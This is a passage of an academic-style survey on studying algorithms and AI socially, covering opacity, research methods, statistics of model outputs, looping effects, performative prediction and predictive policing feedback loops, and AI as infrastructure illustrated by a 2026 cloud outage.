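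*The production of calculated publics* fits AI assistants least well. It refers to an algorithm presenting a public to itself, as a list of trending topics does. Users don't see one another's conversations with an assistant. Someone can ask what most people think about a tax, but the reply may not be based on any count of opinions.

Gillespie called his list provisional, and it has a gap when applied to AI assistants. The algorithms he had in mind choose among things people have written or posted. Even when a search engine ranks a false page first, someone wrote that page. An assistant can produce a false sentence that nobody wrote, so a critic has to ask how the text was produced as well as why this user saw it.

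### Does the word need a strict meaning?

An assistant runs many algorithms, so it is not itself an algorithm in Kowalski's sense. *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique* (Carrigan, 2019) discusses a 2017 article by Nick Seaver on this problem. Carrigan notes that social scientists who write about algorithms often mean larger processes with an algorithmic component. Seaver thought the word "algorithm" appealed partly because it sounded technically specific.

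In *Algorithms and their others*, Paul Dourish, who trained as a computer scientist, wants scholars to use the word "algorithm" with some precision. He gives two reasons. The word is a working term in a profession, and ethnographers should respect the terms of the people they study. Critics who give the word their own meaning are also unlikely to persuade the engineers whose work they hope to change.

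He therefore separates the algorithm from four things that people confuse with it. The first is automation in general, meaning the use of computers to monitor and manage people. The second is code. A program also reads files, checks for errors and keeps logs, none of which a programmer would call the algorithm, and a sound algorithm can be implemented in faulty code, as happened with the Heartbleed security flaw. The third is a system's architecture. The algorithm that prevents internet congestion runs on both computers in a connection, often in software from different companies, so it isn't in any one place. The fourth is the running machine. Countries that no longer test nuclear weapons simulate them instead, and a faster computer makes new designs practical even though the simulation's algorithm has not changed.

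In the Social Science Space interview *Nick Seaver on Dissecting the Algorithmic Organism* (2018), Seaver's "extremely loose" definition of an algorithm is "whatever someone says it is". He calls algorithms "multiple", a term from the philosopher Annemarie Mol, meaning that people with different ideas and jobs create different versions of an algorithm through what they do. Users of a dating site, for example, guess how the matching works and change their behaviour to suit. Their guesses may be wrong, but the engineers have to allow for the odd behaviour that results, so the users have changed the system. Seaver also suspects that strict definitions help keep outsiders out. Nobody minds when an engineer uses "algorithm" loosely, but an anthropologist who does so seems not to know the subject.

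Dourish and Seaver disagree less than this contrast suggests. Dourish denies that algorithms have a fixed essence, and Seaver grants that the textbook definition is useful for judging efficiency. They differ in the research each would encourage. If a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, the cause might be the procedure, a programming error, an out-of-date record, or a clerk who treats a score as a verdict. Each needs a different repair. Dourish's vocabulary distinguishes these causes, while Seaver's lets all four count as "the algorithm". Seaver's approach is better at explaining why a system that engineers and users keep changing works differently from one month to the next. His dating-site example shows that false beliefs about a system can have real effects on it, though he does not claim that this makes the beliefs true.

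### Three kinds of opacity

However researchers define an algorithm, they often cannot see how it works. In a 2016 article, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons for this, and Dourish uses her distinction to ask when an outside audit would help. The first is that companies guard their algorithms as trade secrets, which a law compelling disclosure would address. The second is lack of expertise. Reading code is a specialised skill, so disclosure to people without it achieves little. They would have to rely on experts, as investors rely on accountants, and Dourish recalls that this reliance failed badly at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

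The third reason applies only to machine learning. A program that recognises handwriting learns from thousands of examples and contains no description of the letter A. The patterns it relies on need not correspond to anything a person would name. Full access to the program and training in computer science would not turn those patterns into reasons a person could understand. Dourish writes that a card company may similarly block a purchase as suspicious without being able to say what was suspicious about it.

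In *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, Christin (2020) adds size as a fourth reason algorithms are opaque. Google's services ran on more than two billion lines of code, so even its programmers may be unable to find the part responsible for a given result.

These reasons combined in 2011, when supporters of Occupy Wall Street noticed that their protest never appeared among Twitter's trending topics. Some suspected censorship. Twitter's engineers denied it, but they could not explain the absence either. They knew the formula, which the company kept secret, but could not reconstruct the millions of passing messages it had processed.

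An auditor can count such a system's errors without being able to explain any of its decisions. Dourish's conclusion that an audit cannot reveal what the system has learned is therefore too strong if it suggests that audits are useless here. Christin cites a study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial face-analysis tools on a varied set of faces. They were able to establish that the tools misclassified darker-skinned women most often without knowing why.

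### Kitchin's six methods

Kitchin describes six ways to study algorithms and recommends combining them, because each misses something. The most direct is to *examine the source code*, follow it through successive versions, or rewrite it for other machines. One group of scholars rewrote a one-line program for other machines and found subtle differences in what it produced. Reading the code lets researchers see which rules a program contains. But large programs are often so tangled that even the programmers who wrote them struggle with them, few social scientists can read them, and the code alone reveals little about how people use it.

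Researchers can also *write an algorithm themselves* and record their decisions. Malte Ziewitz did this with a procedure for choosing a random walk through a city, and found that the task kept changing as he worked. The ghost-estates count provides the same kind of evidence, as we know about the change from 25 to 50 per cent only because the people who made it wrote it down. However, researchers find it hard to give a reliable account of their own behaviour, and they seldom get to write the systems that matter most to other people.

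When the code is secret, investigators can still *reverse engineer* an algorithm by feeding in chosen inputs and working backwards from the outputs. Two researchers typed the same terms into Google from different places and got different suggestions, and the *Wall Street Journal* used invented customer profiles to see whether online shops varied their prices. Such tests can show that location or profile affects the output, but they seldom recover the actual rule, and companies try to block the automated accounts needed for thorough testing. Many audits, including some that regulators now require, work on the same principle.

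None of this establishes what the designers intended, so researchers also *interview programmers or join a coding team*. Scott Rosenberg spent three years following one company's attempt to build a new product, with access to its meetings and chat rooms, and Yuri Takhteyev worked as a programmer on an open-source project in Rio de Janeiro. Both learned a great deal about how people make software, though Kitchin notes that neither examined a particular algorithm in detail.

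More broadly, researchers can *unpack the whole assemblage* around a system by studying tenders, laws, company documents, trade fairs and, now, the cloud services it runs on. This can explain why an organisation decided to automate something, but it usually takes a team. Finally, researchers can *watch algorithms at work in the world*. After the earthquake in Haiti, for instance, people used ordinary web and mobile applications to coordinate relief, which nobody could have predicted from the code. This is the only one of the six methods in which researchers directly observe what happens to the people affected.

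Kitchin also warned against generalising from a single encounter with an algorithm. Google or Facebook may run dozens of versions at once, and the one a user sees now may be gone in five seconds. He recommended comparing several cases or repeating an experiment under different conditions.

### Fieldwork among engineers, journalists and judges

Ethnographers study people by spending time with them, which is difficult when those people work at a company that restricts access to its offices. Seaver responds in the Social Science Space interview that anthropologists have dealt with secrecy before, in studies of Freemasons and stage magicians. For his research on music recommendation, he interviewed people in different jobs and went to conferences and hackathons, where engineers talk more freely.

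He often asked them to explain techniques he already understood, because people use comparisons when they teach. Some compared their work to gardening or plumbing, others to policing, and someone who sees the job as policing may well make different choices from someone who sees it as gardening. One engineer he got to know, on a team building automatic playlists, would change the weight given to popularity or tempo, listen to the result, and then ask colleagues to listen. The engineer had no formula for deciding when to stop. Such observation can show where human judgement enters a system that looks automatic from outside, but not how much any one judgement changed what listeners heard.

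Christin has mostly studied the people who use such systems. The first of her three research strategies is "refraction", named after the bending of light as it passes from one medium to another. In newsrooms in the United States and France, she watched journalists use software that reports in real time how many people are reading each article. Journalists in some newsrooms dismissed the figures as "vanity metrics" and a sign of market pressure, while those in others welcomed them as democratic feedback. Studying the software's design alone would not have revealed its effect on journalism.

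Her second strategy is comparison. With Sarah Brayne, she compared police departments that use predictive software with criminal courts that use risk scores for defendants. Police officers and legal professionals both feared that the tools would put them under surveillance and make their skills redundant. But legal professionals often found the risk scores mysterious, while the police did not find their software especially opaque. Police departments, which are more hierarchical, also put the tools into practice more strictly than courts did. Christin says that comparison can help explain the inner workings of even secret algorithms, but her example only shows how officials used the tools and what they believed about them, and those beliefs could be mistaken.

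The third strategy, triangulation, uses platforms as research aids. An ethnographer might enter names and terms from a study into a search or recommendation system and check the results for people or cases the fieldwork has missed. This can widen a sample, but it also introduces the platform's biases, so it cannot replace a random sample.

### Reading a model's outputs closely

Literary scholars use close reading, which means paying slow attention to the wording and structure of a text. They assume that somebody chose each word. A language model, however, generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one, usually with some randomness, and the process repeats. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) describes a tool for reading model-generated text with these probabilities displayed.

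The tool shows two models' answers to the same request side by side and colours each token by how probable it was. A reader can click on a token to see the alternatives. Berry asked two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, about an essay by the novelist Italo Calvino. At the twenty-sixth token of its answer, Gemini's word had a probability of 11.76 per cent, so several others were nearly as likely, while GPT-4o's word had a probability of 49.27 per cent. Other settings repeat the same request, vary its wording, or change the "temperature", which controls how random each choice of token is.

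This gives a critic a record of which words could easily have been different, which ordinary close reading cannot provide. An interpretation that relies heavily on a word with an 11 per cent probability should probably wait for a second run. By the twenty-sixth token, the two models were continuing different sentences, so their percentages do not measure uncertainty about the same thing, although Berry takes the contrast as a sign that the models are uncertain in different places. A low probability may also mean only that several synonyms would have worked. The method also depends on companies releasing the probabilities, which not all of them do.

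### Why one output proves little

Offert and Dhaliwal think that critics of AI, themselves included, have been careless about evidence. A typical critique quotes one request and one absurd answer, then judges the whole system by that exchange. They call this "humanities red teaming", after the security practice of attacking a system to find its faults. Such critiques also date quickly. Many critics built arguments on image generators drawing hands with too many fingers, and those arguments no longer hold because newer models have fixed the problem. Offert and Dhaliwal point out that even Alan Turing's test was statistical. He predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling machine from human after five minutes, and checking that requires many questioners.

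Offert and Dhaliwal trace the habit partly to the idea that AI is a black box, knowable only through its inputs and outputs, which would make typing in requests the only method available. But engineers assemble new systems from known parts, often including whole earlier models, and critics can study that history. Critics who don't may end up with folk theories that sound right but have little to do with how the systems work. This is a useful corrective, but it doesn't resolve Burrell's third kind of opacity. Knowing a model's history does not explain a particular answer, and Offert and Dhaliwal accept that there is no easy way to infer what a network does from its weights.

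Finally, Offert and Dhaliwal criticize the picture of software as a stack, in which a given input passes through fixed layers and always produces the same output. They cite Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* as an influential example of inferring the underlying structure from a failure on the screen. Noble found that a Google search for "black girls" put sexually explicit results on the first page, while a search for "white girls" did not. Offert and Dhaliwal accept her conclusion, which other methods support, but question how she reached it. Companies constantly show different users different versions of a service, and generative models add randomness, so the next person may encounter a different system. Offert and Dhaliwal suggest thinking in terms of "pipelines", in which data, models and instructions keep feeding into one another. This is closer to how current assistants work,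 but they do not use the idea in a study, so it is not yet clear whether it leads to better findings. They also propose more openness to technical work and a return to close reading, and Berry's tool is one attempt to combine the two.

A single result can mislead. Suppose a critic asks an assistant for two letters of reference, in requests that differ only in the candidate's name, and the word "brilliant" appears in James's letter but not in Emily's. If the assistant uses the word in 30 per cent of such letters, whatever the name, the chance of this result is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 per cent. The reverse result is equally likely, so in 42 per cent of trials the critic would find a difference between the candidates even though the name had no effect.

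Suppose the critic now requests 200 letters for each name and finds "brilliant" in 90 of James's and 60 of Emily's. If the name made no difference, a gap at least that wide would occur in only about one in 500 such experiments. This is good evidence of unequal treatment, at least for this wording, these two names and this version of the model. Other names and wordings would need separate tests.

A single output can still show that a system is able to produce a certain thing. If an assistant prints a private person's real home address once, researchers know that it can happen and need repeated trials only to find out how often it does.

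## How predictions change what they measure

Classifying people and making predictions about them can change what the next round of data records, because people learn how others have classified them and officials act on a model's predictions. By contrast, a researcher who asks an AI assistant for 200 letters of reference can usually assume that the early requests do not affect the later ones.

### The looping effect

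The philosopher Ian Hacking described one version of this, which he called the looping effect, in his 2006 London Review of Books essay *Making Up People*. His main example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in patients who had two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added the higher numbers to the standard symptoms, and therapists encouraged patients to bring out more. Many also believed the cause was childhood sexual abuse that the patient had forgotten, and patients who knew the theory recovered memories that matched it.

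Hacking divides the story into five parts, which Kitchin and Lauriault present as the stages of a loop:

1. *Classification*: multiple personality, a disorder with a list of symptoms.
2. *The people classified*: unhappy patients, who came to understand themselves through the diagnosis.
3. *Institutions*: clinics, an international society, weekend courses for therapists and television talk shows.
4. *Knowledge*: what the institutions taught as fact, such as that 5 per cent of the population had the disorder.
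5. *Experts*: the professionals who produced this knowledge, judged it and treated patients by it.

Experts complete the loop when they revise the classification to fit patients it has already changed. Hacking wrote of a "five-part framework" and expected the weight of each part to differ between cases, so the order is only a guide.

A condition can have a biological cause and still loop, and Hacking does not claim that doctors invent illnesses. He thinks it absurd to say that there were no high-functioning autistic people in 1950, but nobody then thought of themselves in that way or dealt with family and employers on that basis. Looping makes trends hard to interpret. An early survey in Camberwell, London, found 4.5 autistic children per 10,000, and American surveys reported in 2006 found 57. Researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from wider definitions and more alert doctors.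 Hacking's evidence is historical, so it cannot show how many patients would have developed the same symptoms without the diagnosis.

Hacking holds that only people can loop in this way, because they have to be aware of the classification and identify with it. Other philosophers dispute this (Epoché Magazine, 2018). Kitchin and Lauriault extend the loop to places and things, arguing that people treat an object according to its label. On Hacking's view, software that labels a street "high risk" starts a looping effect only if the residents find out.

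### Performativity

Performativity is the broader idea that a model or prediction can help cause or change what it describes, whether or not anyone is aware of it. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie (2006) recalls the sociologist Robert K. Merton's example of a bank run, in which fear of bankruptcy leads to bankruptcy. The book is about finance, including the Black–Scholes–Merton model for pricing options (contracts that give a right to buy or sell something later at a set price). Economists published the model in 1973, the year the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago.

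MacKenzie distinguished three kinds of performativity, summarised in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026). In the generic kind, people merely use a model. In the effective kind, using it changes what they do. In the "Barnesian" kind, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, its use makes the world more like the model, as when traders used the options formula and prices moved towards it. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford discuss the reverse, cases where people's use of a model creates events that contradict it.

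Fybish and Susnjak (2026) give two hospital examples in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If another model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange extra care that prevents the readmission. The first prediction would be scored as right and the second as wrong, although the second did more good. An accuracy score calculated after deployment can therefore mislead unless someone also records what staff did in response.

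### How patrols produce records

Predictive policing is the most studied example in the critical literature. PredPol, an American company, adapted its algorithm from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. The program divides a city into squares and gives each a background rate of crime. Every recorded crime raises the predicted rate in its square, and the effect fades over time. Officers patrol the squares with the highest predictions and record the offences they see. The program then uses those records to make the next day's predictions.

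In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested what this could do in Oakland, California. They chose drug offences because they could estimate drug use without police data, by combining a national health survey with a simulated population of the city. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly, but in 2010 two areas with mostly poor and non-white residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

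Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent targeted patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. This result involves no feedback, because the program only carried forward an existing pattern. To test feedback, they ran a second simulation in which each targeted patrol increased the crimes recorded in its square by 20 per cent. The gap in predicted crime between targeted squares and other squares grew over the year. Because Lum and Isaac chose the 20 per cent figure, the simulation shows that the feedback loop can occur but not how strong it is in any real city.

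PredPol told Mic that it left drug crime out of its predictions because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), that she and Isaac had picked drugs because an independent survey existed, and that any police record depends on where officers look and who calls them. She is right about police records, but the size of the Oakland disparity does not apply to burglary, which victims have more reason to report. The Markup (2021) adds that Lum and Isaac's study used no predictions that PredPol had supplied to a police force.

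### An urn with two districts

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed a simplified mathematical model of the process. The model has one officer, two districts and an urn containing a ball for each past crime record, coloured by district. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour to the urn.

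Suppose a day's patrol finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in East and 11 per cent of the time in West, but the urn starts with 60 East balls and 40 West balls because the police used to favour East. The expected number of new records on the first day is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.060 for East and 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.044 for West. East therefore supplies 58 per cent of new records, although it has only 48 per cent of the crime (10 out of 21), and the data appear to confirm that it is the more dangerous district.

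Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run the program sends every patrol to the district with the higher rate, even when the rates are as close as these. If the rates are equal, the split of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls, so it doesn't show that the districts are alike. Calls from residents reduce the error because they come in regardless of where the officer is. The table applies their formula to two pairs of rates. In the last column, calls and patrol discoveries have equal weight.

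| Crime rates in East and West | East's true share of crime | East's long-run share of patrols, discoveries only | East's long-run share, discoveries and calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 47.6% | 0% | 46.4% |
| 10% and 30% | 25.0% | 0% | 17.7% |

The "long run" can be extremely long, however. In the example with 60 and 40 balls, if chance evens out, West needs about 65,000 days of patrols, or 178 years, to draw level with East. For a single officer with a long memory, the more realistic danger is that an old bias persists, and a runaway towards one district is unlikely. Patrols shift faster when a program discards old records. When Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing per round and used the Oakland data, the urn sent all patrols to the busiest district in simulations of 1,000 days. When they paired that district with the second busiest, it should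 have received 57 per cent of patrols in proportion to estimated drug use.

Ensign and colleagues also found that police can correct the problem by discarding a larger share of the records from the district that officers visit more. If East gets 60 per cent of patrols, the police keep 40 per cent of the crimes that officers discover there, and 60 per cent of those in West. Expected new records become 0.060 × 0.4 = 0.024 for East and 0.044 × 0.6 = 0.0264 for West. East then has 47.6 per cent of the new records, which matches its true share of crime. A police force could do this without changing the software, but the method relies on officers finding crime at the true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting and discovery vary by area and type of crime. Their urn model also assumes that patrols don't prevent crime.

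### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses evidence from real patrols. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received daily maps with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. An algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a human analyst chose them on others. Which method was used each day was random, and the officers did not know which map they had. The table gives total arrests across the three divisions, with one division's figures adjusted for an unequal number of days.

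| People arrested | Days with analysts' maps | Days with the algorithm's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2,245 (41.0%) | 2,164 (40.6%) |
| Latino | 2,470 (45.2%) | 2,447 (46.0%) |
| White | 755 (13.8%) | 714 (13.4%) |

The proportions hardly differ. If the source of the map made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 70 per cent of such trials. Because the trial was randomised, this is good evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm did not quickly change the racial make-up of arrests across these divisions.

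The results inside the boxes are less clear. Police made 169 arrests there on analysts' days, 82 of them of Black people, and 326 on the algorithm's days, 182 of them of Black people. Reported crime was also much higher in the algorithm's boxes, and arrests per crime did not increase significantly in any division. In the Southwest division, where most of these arrests took place, the Black share of arrests went from 70 to 76 per cent. The test across all three divisions found no significant change in the racial make-up of arrests, but with only 495 arrests it could easily have missed a modest one.

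The trial compared the algorithm with analysts who may have had biases of their own, so it cannot show that either method was fair. Brantingham and colleagues say that their analysis gives no guidance on whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and that they did not count stops and searches. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and they warn that there may be reason for pessimism if a police force used arrests or drug offences instead. They disclose in the published version that Brantingham and Mohler, two of the three authors, co-founded PredPol, which gave the two a financial interest in the result.

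The trial's design was also poorly suited to detecting feedback. The two methods alternated within the same divisions, so crimes recorded under one became part of the history available to the other. A feedback loop that took years to build up would affect both methods, and comparing them would not reveal it. The Los Angeles trial is therefore compatible with Lum and Isaac's simulation. The simulation models what can happen when a program learns from discretionary arrests, while the trial measured what happened over some months when a program learned mainly from victims' reports.

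Victims' reports can also skew predictions. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, cite a simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims reported less received fewer predicted hotspots than their crime warranted. Their own simulation, of 300 days in Baltimore, compares PredPol's method with hot-spot policing, the older practice of sending officers wherever crimes have recently clustered. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol's method was more accurate on average in seven of eight settings and usually treated Black and white neighbourhoods more equally. Semsar and colleagues conclude that it also built up bias faster, although on one of their measures a hot-spot method that used the past month's crimes did so fastest in most settings. In some cases the bias shifted towards over-policing white neighbourhoods.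 Knowing that a feedback loop exists is therefore not enough to tell which residents it will harm, or whether dropping the software would end it.

### The mathematics of performative prediction

Economists worried about such loops long before software could cause them. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that forecasting an economy was impossible, because people would react to any authoritative forecast. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him in 1954. They showed that some forecast will still come true after people react to it, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Suppose a candidate would get 56 per cent of the vote after a forecast of 50 per cent, and would lose a fifth of a point for every point the forecast rises above that. A forecast of 56 would be wrong,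 because the candidate would get 54.8, but a forecast of 55 would produce a result of 55.

Machine learning needs a more general version, because a model makes many predictions about different people and developers keep retraining it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, supplied one. Standard theory assumes that training examples come from one fixed distribution, D, which specifies how common each kind of case is. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ). The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, and D(θ) is the distribution that results once people use the model with those weights. Retraining then follows the rule

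θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here z is one case, meaning what the model knows about a person together with the outcome. The loss, ℓ, is the size of the model's error on that case, and t counts the rounds of retraining. In words, developers fit each new model to the data that the previous model helped to create. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same weights. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

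ε < γ / β

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data. It limits how far the distribution can shift when the weights change by a given amount.
- γ (gamma) measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the weights move away from their best values.
- β (beta) limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the weights change.

If the world reacts weakly enough to the model, each round of retraining shrinks the model's distance to the stable point by at least a fixed proportion. If it reacts too strongly, retraining may never settle. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is always 0 when the prediction is 0.5 or more, and always 1 otherwise. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The same could happen to a traffic forecast if drivers avoided every road it predicted would be busy.

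Their coin-tossing example can also be applied to loans, though the numbers are unrealistically high. When a bank charges everyone the same interest rate, 70 per cent of one group of borrowers default and 30 per cent of another. The bank fits a model to these figures and charges the first group more interest. The higher cost raises that group's default rate to 74 per cent, while cheaper loans lower the other group's to 26 per cent. After another round of fitting and pricing, the rates are 74.8 and 25.2 per cent, and they eventually converge on 75 and 25. The predictions then match the outcomes exactly, and the bank cannot tell from its data that its own interest rates caused part of the gap.

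Another model can have a smaller error than the stable one. If the bank predicts 83 and 17 per cent, actual defaults move to about 77 and 23. The predictions are too extreme, but the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because people's behaviour has become easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error in this way *steering*, as opposed to learning, and connect it with the power of large platforms over their users. They also compare stable points to echo chambers. In the urn example with equal crime rates, a 60–40 split of patrols produces a 60–40 split of new records, so the police would see no reason to change the patrols.

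The convergence result rests on strong assumptions, including that the loss curves upwards in every direction as the model's weights change. This is rarely true of neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) places the condition on the model's predictions instead, and proves that retraining gets close to a stable model. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that retraining converges in a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. Neither result guarantees that the stable model is fair or desirable.

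### Feedback from generative AI

A company's product can also change the data the company later learns from. Lum and Isaac mention Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu outbreaks from Google searches and predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Many observers blamed a change in Google's search suggestions, which had begun to offer flu-related searches to people who were not ill.

Chatbots could cause something similar in writing, if people adopt a model's style and developers train later models on the result. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha tested the first step in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025). They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about cultural topics, with or without suggestions from a model. With suggestions, the Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans'. The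 experiment shows this effect in short pieces written with the model's help, and the effect may not last once people write alone.

The second half is training on model output, which can erase rare expressions. Suppose an expression appears in one in a million of the texts a model writes, and a developer trains a new model solely on a million of them. The chance that none of them contains the expression is about 37 per cent. If that happens, the new model has no examples to learn from, and later generations trained in the same way are unlikely to recover the expression. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues observed this kind of loss in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), where rare material disappeared first. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original human text in each round. Developers usually mix and filter their sources, so the experiment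 is better evidence about what careless reuse would do than about current products. Neither study followed people's AI-assisted writing into the training of a later commercial model.

### What the equations leave out

D(θ) expresses the central point of performativity precisely, and lets researchers ask when a feedback loop settles, how fast, and whom it harms. It also covers people who respond to a model deliberately. In Fybish and Susnjak's hospital, a patient who knows that "high-risk" people get extra care might exaggerate symptoms to qualify. This patient only wants a better result from the model, whereas Hacking's patients came to see themselves differently, and their doctors then rewrote the list of symptoms. The equations cannot represent such a change in what a category means, because they keep the definition of the outcome fixed.

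The basic theory also leaves out history, since the same model always produces the same data, whenever someone deploys it. A risk score may well have a different effect in a neighbourhood that has had ten years of heavy patrols than in one that has had none. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as a deliberate simplification and note that researchers have proposed extensions.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* objects that this literature treats performativity as a technical problem to solve. It argues that performativity is instead a condition of all applied machine learning, and that institutions have to keep managing it. The criticism is fair for the early work on convergence but less so for later work. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible however people react, but also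 shows that accurate predictions are often undesirable. The advice to keep managing performativity is also vague compared with the remedy from Ensign and colleagues, which tells a police force which records to discard. Their remedy, however, assumes that patrols should be proportional to crime, a goal they defend only in a footnote. Better data would not settle a disagreement about that goal with residents who want more or fewer patrols.

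## AI as social infrastructure: standards, hidden labour and cloud dependence

A hospital that plans its staffing around a model's predictions comes to rely on that model much as it relies on electricity, and therefore on the people and companies that keep the model running. Susan Leigh Star developed her concept of infrastructure partly through fieldwork on a system that failed to become infrastructure.

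In the early 1990s, computer scientists built the Worm Community System for about 1,400 biologists who studied the worm *C. elegans* in some 120 laboratories. The system linked genetic maps, research notes, a directory of scientists and a newsletter in one library. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, report on visits to 25 of the laboratories. Most of the biologists liked the system and said it was easy to use, but most had not signed on. Many preferred Gopher and Mosaic, early tools for finding things on the internet. The designers had consulted biologists for years, but the system never became the field's main source of information.

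Star and Ruhleder concluded that researchers should ask *when* something is an infrastructure, instead of *what* is one. A household's water supply is infrastructure to a cook, but to a plumber it is something to repair. On this view, the question of whether AI is infrastructure has no general answer. A language model may be infrastructure for an office worker whose email program summarises long threads, but not for a colleague who found the summaries a nuisance and switched them off.

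### Eight properties, tried on built-in AI

Star and Ruhleder list eight properties of infrastructure. The table applies each one to an AI model built into another product, such as an email program or a customer-service system. These products usually connect to the model through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for how one program sends requests to another.

| Property | Meaning | Fit with a built-in AI model |
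|---|---|---|
| Embeddedness | It sits inside other structures and technologies | Good: people open their email and the model comes with it |
| Transparency | People need not assemble it afresh for each task | Mixed: a summary appears unasked, but users must word other requests and check the answers |
| Reach or scope | It extends beyond one event or site | Good: one model can serve many products and countries |
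| Learned as part of membership | Insiders take it for granted and newcomers have to learn it | Uneven: some teams of programmers do, while other workplaces still argue about using it |
| Links with conventions of practice | It shapes people's habits and they shape it | Good: users learn how to word requests, and models learn from how people write |
| Embodiment of standards | It connects to other systems in a standard way | Good for connections, poor for answers |
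| Built on an installed base | It inherits the strengths and limits of older systems | Good: models run on existing networks and draw on old documents and databases |
| Becomes visible upon breakdown | People notice it when it fails | Good for outages, poor for wrong answers |

*Notes on Susan Leigh Star's "The Ethnography of Infrastructure"* (2020) records a ninth property of infrastructure from a later essay by Star, that nobody installs it all at once. AI fits this description well, since companies add models to existing products one feature at a time.

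Standards make AI models only partly interchangeable. Many AI companies accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so a developer can sometimes change supplier by editing a few lines of code. But two models may answer the same request differently, so the developer has to test the product again after every switch. A wall socket, by contrast, delivers the same voltage whichever power station is running. Standard connections also constrain developers. Luitse (2024), in *Platform power in AI*, notes that a platform's APIs and toolkits require developers to fit their own practices and data to the platform's.

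Wrong answers are the worst fit for the idea that infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks. A summary that omits the most important sentence looks like any other summary, whereas a dead telephone line is easy to notice.

*Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (Riva, 2025) applies the same eight properties to search engines, recommendation systems and language models. Riva thinks the one difference from older infrastructure is that AI filters what people see before they start to think about it, while pipes and cables passively carry things. The classification of diseases that Bowker and Star studied also determines what readers of mortality tables can see, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Riva supports the argument with theory and imagined scenarios. To get better evidence, Riva proposes letting people grow used to AI assistance, then taking it away and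 observing what they can no longer do.

### What people learn from an outage

An outage is a crude version of Riva's experiment. Users who had been attending to their own tasks must find substitutes for the system, and in doing so they discover which tasks it supported.

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's hosted email service, Exchange Online, stopped working. Deutscher (2026), in *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*, reports effects in more than 70 countries. Courts postponed cases, an electric vehicle maker postponed its earnings call, and Britain's National Pharmacy Association warned that prescriptions might take longer. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, says the outage lasted more than 24 hours and lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected.

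*Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports the company's account of the cause. In July Microsoft began rolling out a software change with a hidden bug, which ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble until traffic rose while fewer servers than usual were available. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the servers in a key network gateway stopped responding. Microsoft's laboratory tests had missed the bug because they used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026) reports that the company then began to overhaul how it prevents and handles major failures.

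Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, lost features that draw on users' mailboxes, which could happen even if the model itself was working. Organisations that ran the Exchange software on their own machines were unaffected. They depended on the same email software as everyone else but not on Microsoft's servers, so the comparison separates two kinds of dependence that users normally experience as one.

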